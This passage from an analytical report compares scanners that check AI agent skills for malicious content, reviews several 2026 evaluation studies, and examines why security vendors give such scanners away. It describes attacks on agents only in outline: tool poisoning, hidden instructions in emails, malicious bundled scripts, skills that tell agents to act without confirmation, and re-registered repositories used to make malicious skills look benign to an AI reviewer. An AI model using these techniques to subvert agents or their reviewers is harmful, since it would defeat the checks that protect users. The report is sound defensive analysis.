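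That is a defensible design for a program that runs on one engineer's laptop. But Tencent also offers the tool to enterprises, and a team that wants to share it will be tempted to install it on a server that everyone in the office can reach. An attacker could then get in through any compromised laptop in the office.

The scanner is a valuable target for intruders. To use commercial models, it holds API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a paid service. Even without reading the keys, an intruder could start scans and run up the bill. The tool also accepts whole ranges of network addresses, so an intruder could use it to search the company's internal network for vulnerable AI services. Old scan results would provide this information without a new scan. Yang and colleagues list open access to costly computing and leaked API keys among the most serious risks for AI software.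 A carelessly installed copy of their scanner creates the first risk and may create the second.

At least one leak of this general kind has already been reported. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in version 4.0 that disclosed information through the part of the service that returns task details. An attacker could exploit the flaw remotely. OSV's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026) rates it as medium severity and records that exploiting it required no login or special privileges. According to INCIBE, the vendor did not respond to an early report of the flaw.

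Engineers who install the tool can reduce the damage from a break-in by giving it API keys with low spending limits, separate from the keys the shop's live agent uses. They can then cancel the scanner's keys without taking the shop offline. They should also delete old reports, or move them off the server, once they have fixed the problems listed in them.

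## Cisco and NVIDIA scanners for agent skills: what tests on public marketplaces found

Cisco and NVIDIA publish free scanners that do the same job as AI-Infra-Guard's skill checker, but both can also run without a language model. Researchers tested them several times in 2026, and Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills in one study and 91% in another. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the researchers gave the scanner to read and how serious an alert had to be before they counted it.

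### What each scanner reads

The instruction file in an agent skill is usually named SKILL.md. The documentation for version 2.0.11 of Cisco's *Skill Scanner* lists several analysers, each of which reads a different part of the skill:

| Analyser | What it reads | What it looks for | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | All files | Text and code patterns typical of attacks | Yes |
| Bytecode | Compiled Python files | Signs of tampering | Yes |
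| Pipeline | Chains of shell commands | Sensitive data flowing into a risky command | Yes |
| Behavioural | Python files | How data moves through the code | No |
| Language model | SKILL.md and scripts | What the instructions and code mean | No |
| Meta | The other analysers' findings | Likely false alarms | No |
| VirusTotal | Binary files | Known malware | No |
| AI Defense | Text | Threats that Cisco's cloud service recognises | No |

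If the online shop's returns skill contained a command that read the order file and passed it to an upload program, the pipeline analyser should flag it. Users who switch on the language model can run it several times and keep the findings that appear in most runs. Users also choose a strict, balanced or permissive policy, so two companies running the same version of the scanner can get different results for the same skill.

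Cisco's scanner marks a skill as safe (`is_safe` in the code) when it finds nothing of high or critical severity, so a skill with several medium-severity findings still counts as safe. Cisco warns in its documentation that "No findings ≠ no risk", that the scanner "does not certify security", and that high-risk skills also need human review.

NVIDIA released SkillSpector in March 2026, under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Cisco's tool. According to the directory entry *SkillSpector*, it checks for 64 patterns in 16 categories and has an optional language-model stage. The reference page *NVIDIA SkillSpector* adds that it follows data through code, looks up known flaws in a public database and gives each skill a risk score from 0 to 100. It covers more than malware; NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* also mentions excessive permissions and code that does more than the skill's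 description states.

A clean SkillSpector result cannot settle the question NVIDIA offers the tool to help answer, "Is this skill safe to install?" *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study that NVIDIA staff co-wrote, lists three gaps in the tool's coverage: what the skill does when it runs, bundled code that SkillSpector does not inspect, and whether a file is already known as malware.

### Three scanners on one registry

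ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. The study uses a snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May. The data include the registry's final verdict on each skill and the results of three scanners that the registry runs: SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a set of static rules.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Of 41,743 judged clean | Of 25,504 judged suspicious | Of 206 judged malicious |
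|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static rules | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by a single scanner. All three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

Those figures overstate how much the scanners disagreed. SkillSpector flagged at least six times as many skills as either of the others, so the other two could not have flagged most of the same skills. It accounted for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. If the three scanners had flagged skills at random, at the same rates, about 87% of flagged skills would have been flagged by only one scanner, which is more than the study found. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, compared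 with about 49% expected by chance in each case.

The scanners agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, mainly because they inspect different things. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, which detect known malware and bad web addresses. The static rules search for patterns such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. In ClawHub's system, SkillSpector reads a skill's instructions, declared capabilities and metadata, and looks for ways the skill could do harm if something went wrong.

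If the shop's courier skill asked for access to every customer record when it needed only the current order, SkillSpector might flag it, but an antivirus engine would have no known malware to detect. If a returns skill had bland instructions but included a known password stealer among its scripts, the antivirus engine would probably flag it and SkillSpector would probably miss it.

A SkillSpector flag can also be accurate even when the skill isn't malicious. The granola skill, for example, uses the user's logged-in session to copy meeting notes to local files. It does this openly, and the registry judged it clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because a skill that handles a login session could do a lot of damage. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes such findings as "advisory risk signals" that should not block installation by themselves. This is sensible, but when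 a registry puts this kind of advice on nearly half its skills, users have little reason to look closely at any one of them.

### The registry's automated verdicts

The verdicts in the table came from ClawScan, the registry's automated reviewer, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills. ClawScan also takes the three scanners' results as input, so SkillSpector's 75.3% on suspicious skills partly reflects its influence on the verdict. According to the study, SkillSpector and ClawScan may also make the same mistakes because both use language models.

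SkillSpector's 6.8% flag rate on malicious skills is harder to explain. *ClawHub Security Signals* attributes it to malware in bundled code, which SkillSpector did not fully observe. But even a scanner that detected none of this malware should flag malicious skills about as often as clean ones, and SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of clean skills. Perhaps malicious skills have unusually plain instructions. Missing results may also have lowered the rate. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which the study counts as not flagged. The study does not break these down by verdict, so some of the 192 malicious skills without a SkillSpector flag may never have been scanned successfully.

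"Malicious" also covers more than malware here. One of the 206 skills, called browse, openly promotes ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool even if it doesn't harm the person who installs it. Fifty of the 206 were not flagged by any scanner, and ClawScan classified them as malicious based on other evidence, such as their origin and moderation history.

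The study is therefore good evidence that the scanners disagree, but weak evidence about which is right. It calls its own labels a "silver standard" and proposes that people review the disputed cases.

### Human judgement on the same registry

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) collected the registry's scan results on 22 June, when 61,990 listings had a definite result from three scanners. For 23,702 of them (38%), at least one scanner flagged the listing and at least one did not. The same calculation on the May snapshot gives 52%.

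The two percentages may not describe the same tools. Both studies include VirusTotal and static rules, but Xiong and Zhang identify the third tool only as an "LLM scanner". It flagged about 35% of listings, which is closer to ClawScan's 38% in May than to SkillSpector's 49%. It may well have been the registry's own reviewer, so its error rates should not be attributed to SkillSpector.

To measure those error rates, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose exact files they could still obtain. They had an archive from 20 March, and only 276 listings matched it completely. Two people with several years of experience each labelled 180 of these without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review. Weighted to represent all 276 skills, the results were:

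| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static rules | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

VirusTotal's recall looks poor partly because the reviewers counted privacy and financial concerns as well as malware. The precision figures for the LLM scanner and the static rules are too uncertain to rank, since the static rules' 75% could be from 57% to 92%.

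Combining the scanners did not solve the problem. Human reviewers judged that an estimated 24% of the skills that none of the three had flagged still deserved a review. That estimate comes from a pool of fewer than one in 200 of the listings, all of them skills that had not changed since March. The share could be higher or lower among newer or more actively maintained skills.

### Why Cisco's recall was 6.5% in one test and 91% in another

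In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. In August they reported results for Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and SkillFortify, a public scanner by the researcher Varun Pratap Bhardwaj. The results below are for a random fifth of the benchmark, with 1,501 malicious and 447 harmless skills. The counts are approximate because they are derived from the published rates.

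| Scanner | Recall | Malicious skills caught | False positive rate | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 0.065 | 98 | 0.004 | 2 |
| SkillFortify | 0.553 | 830 | 0.421 | 188 |
| SkillSpector | 0.033 | 50 | 0.002 | 1 |

Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector rarely flagged any skills. SkillFortify flagged many, but it did only slightly better than flagging half of all skills at random. In a separate test on skills from three of the collections, SkillSpector detected none of 839 malicious skills.

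Across the whole benchmark, Cisco's scanner flagged 6.4% of malicious skills and 0.8% of harmless ones, so it was eight times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one. A team could use it in this form to catch some malicious skills with very few wasted reviews, as long as nobody assumed that unflagged skills were safe.

The test was hard for these tools, though. Wang and colleagues gave them only each skill's main instruction file, without the scripts, and switched off the language models. Cisco's analysers for Python files therefore had nothing to analyse. If an attack was entirely in a script, the instructions may have been harmless, and a scanner would then have been right to pass them. The researchers also counted an alert from Cisco's scanner only if it was high or critical, and one from SkillSpector only if the tool advised against installation.

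Lowering those thresholds helped a little. When medium alerts also counted, Cisco's recall on the whole benchmark rose to 12.7% and its false positive rate to 2.5%. When SkillSpector's milder "caution" result also counted, its recall reached 15.1% and its false positive rate 4.2%. Cisco's scanner ran with a pattern-matching library older than the version it requires, and Wang and colleagues limit their claims to that set-up.

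The instruction files contained clues that the scanners missed. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these files, and it caught 1,448 of the 1,501 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 42 of the 447 harmless ones. However, on collections left out of its training data, it flagged 62% of the harmless skills. Much of what it had learned was probably the writing style of particular collections, which would be little help in judging a new skill on a real marketplace.

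*The Devil Wears Markdown*, published in November, tested Cisco's scanner on complete skills, 80 malicious and 60 harmless, and counted any alert as a detection. With its default analysers, the scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills (91%) and flagged 33 of the harmless ones (55%). The researchers chose the one-alert threshold on a separate set of 560 skills, so they did not tune it to the test set.

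The jump from 6.5% to 91% is unlikely to come entirely from a different choice of malicious skills, because MalSkillBench supplied half of those in the November corpus and nearly half of those that Wang and colleagues used. The complete files and the much lower threshold are more likely causes, although nobody has tested their effects separately on the same skills.

Counting every alert also made the scanner so noisy. The typical malicious skill and the typical harmless skill each produced one alert, so a team could not tell them apart by the number of alerts. Some of the 33 false alarms may have been correct, because many of the harmless skills came from a public list that the researchers had not checked for security problems, but that probably doesn't account for most of them.

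Adding a language model made the result worse. With Qwen3 8B, a small model that the researchers ran locally, Cisco's scanner caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. However, the researchers also changed the threshold from any alert to Cisco's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, so the model may not be the only cause. They tested only one model, and a larger one might have done much better, since AI-Infra-Guard's false positive rate varied more than fifteenfold depending on the model.

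The same study presents its own system, which runs each skill in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the harm it can do) and uses much larger models to assess the evidence. This system also caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills but flagged only five harmless ones. Observing a skill's behavior is clearly valuable, but each sandbox run could take up to five minutes, while Cisco's documentation shows a scan that took 0.15 seconds.

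### Asking the model a more precise question

Some risky instructions are not malicious. A returns skill might tell the shop's agent to issue refunds "without asking for confirmation" because its author found the prompts tedious. If a fraudster later tricks the agent into issuing a refund, no one will have a chance to stop the payment.

In October, *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) tested whether scanners detect instructions like this, which loosen human oversight. The test covered version 2.2.1 of Cisco's scanner and version 2.12.0 of SkillSpector, each with and without OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The scanners were run on 400 short pieces of text from skills, such as sentences, bullet points and lines of code, and 61 of these pieces loosened oversight. A piece counted as detected if the scanner raised an alert of medium or higher severity about it.

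Sanko and Tian also asked GPT-5.4 their own question without using either scanner. They asked whether the text concerned human control over the agent, whether it instructed the agent or only described something, and whether the person would end up with more or less control.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Cisco, rules only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
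| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| A flag from either scanner, both with GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 with the oversight question | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, can also be worked out from counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all real problems)

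With the oversight question, GPT-5.4 raised about 52 flags, 37 of them correct, for an F1 of 0.65 (74 / (52 + 61)). The two scanners together raised about 111 flags, 31 of them correct, for an F1 of 0.36 (62 / (111 + 61)). The best F1 from a single scanner was 0.34, and a plain list of keywords did almost as well.

Many of the false alarms were on instructions that protect the user. One of SkillSpector's rules flagged "do not auto-approve" and "never overwrite silently" as well as their opposites. About 23% of the flags from SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 fell on text that tightened oversight, compared with 4% when GPT-5.4 was asked the oversight question. SkillSpector's flags also did little to distinguish skills that loosened oversight from unrelated ones. With GPT-5.4, it flagged 90% of the skills whose sampled text loosened oversight and 85% of those whose sampled text had nothing to do with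 it.

Sanko and Tian conclude that the question given to the model limited the scanners, since the model itself was the same. That is mostly convincing, but the comparison favors their method because they labelled the test set with the same written definitions that they gave to GPT-5.4, and the scanners did not have those definitions. Cisco and NVIDIA also designed their tools mainly to find attacks and vulnerabilities, and an author's wish for fewer confirmation prompts is not an attack. The result suggests that either company could improve its scanner with little effort by adding a question about oversight to those it already gives the model.

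### Which results can be compared

The five studies used different set-ups, and most of their headline figures do not belong in one ranking.

| Study | What the scanners read | What counted as a flag | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawHub Security Signals* | Skills in the registry's own system | A "suspicious" or "malicious" status | An automated reviewer |
| Xiong and Zhang | Skills in the registry's own system | A "suspicious" or "malicious" status | Two people |
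| Wang and colleagues | The instruction file only, without a language model | A high or critical alert from Cisco, or SkillSpector's advice not to install | Existing public collections |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Complete skills | Any alert, or Cisco's unsafe verdict when the language model was on | Existing public collections |
| Sanko and Tian | Skill files, scored one short piece of text at a time | A medium or higher alert about that text | One researcher, with a language model as second labeller |

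Sanko and Tian provide the fairest comparison of the two vendors' tools because they ran both scanners on the same files, with the same model and severity threshold. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 found about three times as many of the oversight problems as Cisco's scanner, but a smaller share of its flags were correct. This result does not show which scanner is better at finding malware. Wang and colleagues also gave both tools the same files, but a "high" alert from Cisco and a "do not install" from SkillSpector are not equally strict, so the gap between 6.5% and 3.3% is too small to support a conclusion.

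Cisco's 6.5% is not directly comparable with the recall of more than 94% that Tencent's developers reported for AI-Infra-Guard with several models. AI-Infra-Guard had a language model and the complete skills, while Cisco's scanner had neither. The two tests do share some material, since SkillTrustBench supplied most of the harmless skills in the larger benchmark and more than a third of the malicious ones. SkillSpector's 6.8% on ClawHub and 3.3% in the benchmark may be similar only by coincidence, because the labels, files and thresholds were all different.

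Differences between software versions add to the difficulty. Cisco's documentation describes version 2.0.11, Sanko and Tian used 2.2.1, and the other two tests of Cisco's scanner used different snapshots of its code. *ClawHub Security Signals* recommends that future releases of its data record scanner versions. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a later result reflects a better scanner or an easier set of skills.

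Neither Cisco nor NVIDIA appears to have published a reply to the independent tests. Cisco does warn that its scanner's coverage is incomplete, which is consistent with the low recall, but it doesn't indicate how low recall is. NVIDIA staff come closest to a response in the ClawHub study, where they argue that SkillSpector's findings are advice. This is a fair answer to complaints about flags on harmless skills, but it does not account for the malicious skills that the tool missed. It is also hard to reconcile with the tool's output, which can include an instruction not to install something.

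### Flags and the surrounding code

Skill scanners usually analyze a skill without the project it belongs to, which may explain a command that looks alarming. For example, a skill that deletes cloud servers is less suspicious in the repository of a server-management tool than in that of a recipe app.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much taking the project into account changes scan results. They first collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills it scanned from ClawHub and 14.0% of those from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Scanners also disagreed about the Skills.sh skills. Five scanners all checked 27,111 of them, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of these, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 skills were flagged by all five.

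The researchers then drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that had both a high or critical alert from Cisco's scanner and a high score from their own analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.3. They could download the surrounding repository for 2,887 of them. For each of these, they gave a language model parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three code files, and used it to assess whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

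Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. About 72% at least moderately matched the subject of their project. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on every skill its scanners flag.

The fall from 2,887 to 15 strongly suggests that most of the original flags were false alarms, but it probably overstates how safe the skills were. The 15 come from repositories that looked suspicious as a whole, so a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable repository might not be among them. Holzbauer and colleagues also gave 121 of the skills (4.2%) a low score for support from their repositories, and a cautious reviewer would also check those. The sample left out ClawHub, where skills have no repository to compare, so the 0.52% does not apply to that registry, which the two studies of scanner disagreement used.

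Two human reviewers looked at 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. With a sample this small, up to about 18% of all flagged repositories could still be malicious.

An attacker could also supply context that makes a malicious skill look harmless to the language model. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names anyone could have registered again. Whoever did so could copy the original project's code and documentation and add a malicious skill that fitted them.

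## Why companies give scanners away in a crowded market

Cisco, NVIDIA, Tencent and Snyk each maintain a free scanner for agent skills. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, publishes Agent Scan, which also covers agents and MCP servers. All four companies are paying engineers to build much the same thing. Each sells other products that a free scanner might help to sell, but the connection is much closer for some than for others, and that probably has a large effect on which tools stay free.

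### The market in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents, including 42 labeled open source and 28 labeled acquired or parent-owned. Large companies' share is probably higher than the 28 suggests, because the index does not apply that label to products they built themselves, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails or Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

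The index sorts the tools into six categories. The last column shows what each might do for the online shop:

| Category | Tools | Use at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime security and posture | 23 | Find every agent the company runs and watch what each one does |
| Prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails | 17 | Block the email with hidden white text before the agent reads it |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 | Limit which tools the agent can reach, and check the courier's server for poisoned descriptions |
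| Red teaming and evaluation | 16 | Attack the agent before a fraudster does |
| Identity and authorisation | 16 | Give the agent its own login, with no access to other customers' records |
| Audit and observability | 13 | Record each step so that staff can trace a bad refund |

The shop needs something from most of these rows. A scanner can show that the agent will forward customers' emails to a stranger, but the shop needs a guardrail or tighter permissions to prevent it. A free scan therefore often finds problems that give the user a reason to buy another product.

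Companies also give away testing tools more often than any other kind. Ten of the 16 red-teaming tools in the Agent Security Index are open source, compared with five of its 17 guardrails. A guardrail handles every message a customer sends, so buyers will pay for speed, reliability and round-the-clock support. They have less reason to pay for these in a scanner, because engineers can rerun a failed scan the next day.

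A buyer can compare these products by licence, price and owner, but the index has no test results for any of them yet. Vendors offer counts instead, but the units are not comparable. Anaconda, which sells software for building AI applications, advertises more than 300 attack categories for its scanner, Enkrypt AI. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 100 attack methods for Dreadnode's platform, while the index lists more than 70 "attack strategies", 600 "transforms" and 130 "scorers" for it.

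### Razors and blades

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole set out an economic explanation for this kind of generosity in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). A company may release a program for the same reason that a razor maker gives away razors, which is to sell more blades. With the cost of publishing and supporting the program added, the condition is

B > S + C

B is the extra profit on whatever the company sells alongside the program, S is the profit it could have made from selling the program itself, and C is the added cost of giving it away. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to be most tempted to give a program away when they could not earn much from it anyway, because they were too small to compete or had fallen far behind the leader.

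Large vendors meet the condition for a different reason, which is that they could sell a scanner but the business would be tiny by their standards. Otto relays a Wall Street Journal report that CrowdStrike, a large security company, is paying $95 million for all of Dreadnode. Three weeks after announcing that deal, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, roughly 460 times as much.

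Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud company could make $2 million a year by selling its scanner and would spend $1 million a year supporting a free one. If it has $10 billion in annual AI sales and keeps 30% as profit, the free scanner breaks even by raising those sales by 0.1%. A start-up with the same scanner and no cloud business would lose its main source of income by giving it away. Even the cloud company couldn't reliably measure a 0.1% effect, so outsiders would struggle to check claims about this motive.

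Cisco's Skill Scanner is one of the free scanners most closely tied to a paid product. It has an optional analyser that sends text to AI Defense, a service Cisco sells, so users who want better detection can turn on the paid product from within the free one. Microsoft's PyRIT is tied nearly as closely to Foundry. Customers who run PyRIT's attacks through Foundry pay for the safety evaluations, and Microsoft's tests of what an agent does with its tools work only in Foundry.

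NVIDIA's scanner, garak, is much less closely tied to what the company sells. NVIDIA's guardrail software is also free, and its main business is selling chips. Companies that trust their chatbots may deploy more of them and need more computing power, but there is no public evidence that garak has led to any chip sales. NVIDIA may simply consider garak worth having, since a small research team costs a chipmaker very little and earns it goodwill among the people who decide whether AI products are safe to launch.

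### Other reasons to publish

Microsoft's AI Red Team had already written PyRIT for its own use, so most of the work was done before the company released it. Publishing the tool still required documentation and support, and it risked embarrassing the company. The existing work made the release easier, but it does not explain why Microsoft chose to publish PyRIT rather than keep it internal.

For a smaller company, the free tool is often a way to find customers. Promptfoo's monthly limit pushes heavy users towards the paid version. Giskard publishes a testing library and sells a platform for red teaming.

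Companies may also release scanners to set a standard, though the evidence for this is thinner. AVID accepts garak's results, Mozilla has built a product on garak, and PyRIT includes a test modelled on one of garak's probes. Someone with a new attack to share therefore has good reason to write it for garak first, which keeps the tool current at little cost to NVIDIA. But most scanners take their shared vocabulary from OWASP, whose list of categories no vendor controls. Mozilla's scanner, Dreadnode's platform and garak can all sort their findings by those categories.

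Companies also hope that outsiders will help improve their scanners. This may work better for AI scanners than it did for older security tools, because an attack can be a paragraph of ordinary English, and people can write one without understanding the rest of the scanner. Some vendors also receive attack data from users' scans, as Promptfoo does by default when it grades replies.

Reputation is another reason. Lerner and Tirole argued that programmers work on free software partly to show their skill to future employers, and that this incentive is stronger when the right audience can see the work. Derczynski's path from a sabbatical project to a research post at NVIDIA fits the theory, whatever the actual motive was. So does the sale of Invariant Labs, a spin-off from the university ETH Zurich. When Snyk (2025) announced that it had bought the company, it praised the team for discovering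 and naming attacks such as "tool poisoning", in which malicious instructions are hidden in tool descriptions. Buyers who can't measure how well a security product works tend to look for people who seem competent.

Scan results can also serve as advertising. Anaconda (2026) reported that Enkrypt AI had scanned 25,000 MCP servers in two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. Anaconda does not report how many of these vulnerabilities a person confirmed, and some skill scanners have flagged more than half of harmless skills. The 73% is therefore better evidence of how often the scanner flags servers than of how many are dangerous.

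### Mozilla's 0DIN and the attacks it holds back

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, pays outside researchers who report ways to break AI models. It built a scanner to monitor leading developers' models and released the scanner under the Apache 2.0 licence on 23 March 2026.

0DIN's scanner uses garak as its engine. 0DIN credits Derczynski and the NVIDIA team, asks readers to support their project, and says it has added a graphical interface, scheduling, reports for large companies, information from the bug bounty, and a "proprietary probe library". According to 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*, the free version has 179 probes in 35 families. Many are presumably garak's own, since garak alone lists more than 190.

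The additions would be useful to the shop. Its engineers could point the scanner at the chat window in a browser, schedule a scan every Sunday night, track the attack success rate from week to week and send their manager a PDF. They could do most of this with garak and some scripting, but a three-person team may never find the time. Any errors from garak's evaluators would still carry over into the charts.

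0DIN's main selling point is its supply of new attacks. The process runs like this:

1. A researcher finds a jailbreak that works on a commercial model and submits it for a reward.
2. 0DIN's staff review it and place it in their classification of jailbreaks.
3. If it is suitable, they turn it into a probe.
4. The probe goes out to users of the scanner.

The timing of the last step depends on the user. In its launch week, 0DIN advertised an invitation-only trial of its hosted service that included "pre-disclosure probes", or attacks it had not yet made public. Users of the free scanner get some of 0DIN's exclusive probes "periodically". 0DIN also offered 19 "bonus 0-days" that week, which are flaws that developers have not had time to fix.

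So the promise of "no paywalled features" is accurate about the software but doesn't cover the attacks, which 0DIN itself calls the part "that matters most". In its announcement, 0DIN says the security community needs shared infrastructure more than another closed product, but it also describes the free scanner as "the delivery mechanism" for its intelligence. 0DIN could sincerely mean both, since Mozilla has a long record of publishing free software and a widely installed scanner is also an excellent place to advertise a better supply of attacks.

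Holding some attacks back has a legitimate safety purpose. If 0DIN published a working jailbreak the day it arrived, anyone could use it before the model's developer had responded. But paying customers can also obtain the attack, because the scanner has to send it to their own applications, where ordinary logs will record it. Giving customers early access therefore weakens the secrecy unless 0DIN vets them carefully.

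The vendor has both safety and revenue reasons to delay releasing a probe, so we cannot tell from the delay alone which matters more. It is normal practice in security to hold a probe until the developer has had a fair chance to fix the flaw, but holding it for months after that would be a commercial decision. A published timetable would help readers tell the difference.

NVIDIA does not sell garak, so it loses little when Mozilla builds a product on the scanner. It also stands to gain, since 0DIN planned at launch to contribute to both garak and PyRIT. A company that made its money selling scans might see the same arrangement as giving its main product to a competitor for free.

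### Six acquisitions

Many of the independent companies in this market have sold themselves to larger ones. Promptfoo went to OpenAI, and six other deals between April 2025 and November 2026 involved companies that test AI applications or protect them from attack:

| Company | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 28 April 2025 | About $500 million |
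| Invariant Labs | Snyk | 24 June 2025 | – |
| Lakera | Check Point | 16 September 2025 | About $300 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | 3 November 2025 | – |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | 4 August 2026 | – |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 2 November 2026 | $95 million |

The prices are press estimates. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites GeekWire for the Protect AI figure. The Lakera figure comes from Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*.

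The buyers gave much the same reason. Palo Alto Networks (2025) wanted to secure AI "end to end from development to runtime", and Check Point (2025) promised a "full end-to-end AI security stack". Snyk and Anaconda each described a single platform. Zscaler also mentioned help with governance rules. This reason has some merit, because customers do have to combine several jobs, but it also suits the seller. A company that already has a contract with a customer can sell it testing far more cheaply than a start-up can win that customer.

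CrowdStrike has bought or agreed to buy companies in many of the index's categories. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it was buying Pangea, which filters prompts, on the same day that Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera. Dreadnode will supply testing. Fiddler AI, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy at the same time as Dreadnode for a reported $400 million, will record what agents do. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike plans to build Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents, and to use Dreadnode's findings to recommend fixes. The scanner would then be one component of the platform, and its findings would help sell the rest.

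The Zscaler deal would also give CrowdStrike SPLX. In its announcement, CrowdStrike emphasized the roughly 8,000 Zscaler customers who do not yet buy from it. If both deals close, CrowdStrike will own two of the six commercial red-teaming platforms listed in the Agent Security Index. Anaconda already owns a third, and the other three are Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan.

Protect AI maintained LLM Guard, a free toolkit that filters a model's inputs and outputs. After Palo Alto Networks bought the company, Protect AI's technology became part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' commercial platform for scanning, red teaming and protecting running applications, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*. The maintainers archived LLM Guard on 9 July 2026, with a notice that it is no longer being developed or maintained.

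Invariant Labs had a free scanner for MCP servers called MCP-Scan. Snyk made no promise about the scanner when it announced its purchase of Invariant Labs, but the tool appears to continue as Agent Scan, with a wider scope.

Lerner and Tirole's reasoning offers a possible explanation. LLM Guard did for free part of what the paid product Prisma AIRS does, so every satisfied user was a potential lost sale. Agent Scan finds problems that users then want help with, and Snyk sells that help. Two cases can't establish a rule, and LLM Guard's maintainers may have moved on to other work. Still, when a free tool changes owners, it makes sense to ask whether it competes with the new owner's product or leads people to it.

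Lakera and Enkrypt AI were already selling their main products. Lakera Guard is still a commercial service, now called Check Point AI Guardrails. Anaconda announced no changes to Enkrypt AI's products or plans for current users, and in November the index still listed a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. CrowdStrike expects to complete the Dreadnode purchase in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027.

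### Two earlier scanners that changed their terms

Network security offers an earlier example of a free scanner leading to a business. Renaud Deraison released Nessus in 1998 as a free scanner that looked for known flaws on networked computers. It became one of the most widely used tools of its kind, and Deraison helped found Tenable, which sold products built around it.

Tenable first charged for immediate access to its new checks, which free users received seven days later. In October 2005, it announced that version 3 of Nessus would be closed source, though still free to download. Deraison said this was because hardly anyone outside had helped improve the scanning engine in six years, while other companies were putting Nessus into products that competed with Tenable's.

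The old version kept its open licence, and volunteers developed it into a separate scanner, OpenVAS. It has survived, largely thanks to Greenbone, a German company founded in 2008 that sells products based on it.

Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns that suggest a bug, followed a similar course two decades later. The company behind it published an open-source engine and a large collection of search rules, and rivals built both into their own products. In December 2024 the company changed the licence on the rules it maintained so that competitors could no longer use them this way. It also moved some features into the paid version, though the engine remained open source.

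About six weeks later, more than ten security companies, including Aikido Security, Endor Labs and Orca Security, announced Opengrep, a fork of the engine. They could move that fast because their own products depended on the engine and they had engineers to spare. OpenVAS started with far fewer resources.

In both cases the company had been selling scanning, or something very close to it, and rivals were using its free work to compete with it, so S in the inequality grew until it outweighed B. NVIDIA and Microsoft are safer, since a rival that builds on garak or PyRIT takes almost no income from them. The risk with a large vendor is neglect, since a manager looking for savings could cut a project that brings in no money. 0DIN and Giskard have more reason to maintain their free tools, because the tools bring in customers, but also more reason to restrict them if a competitor starts selling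 the same thing.

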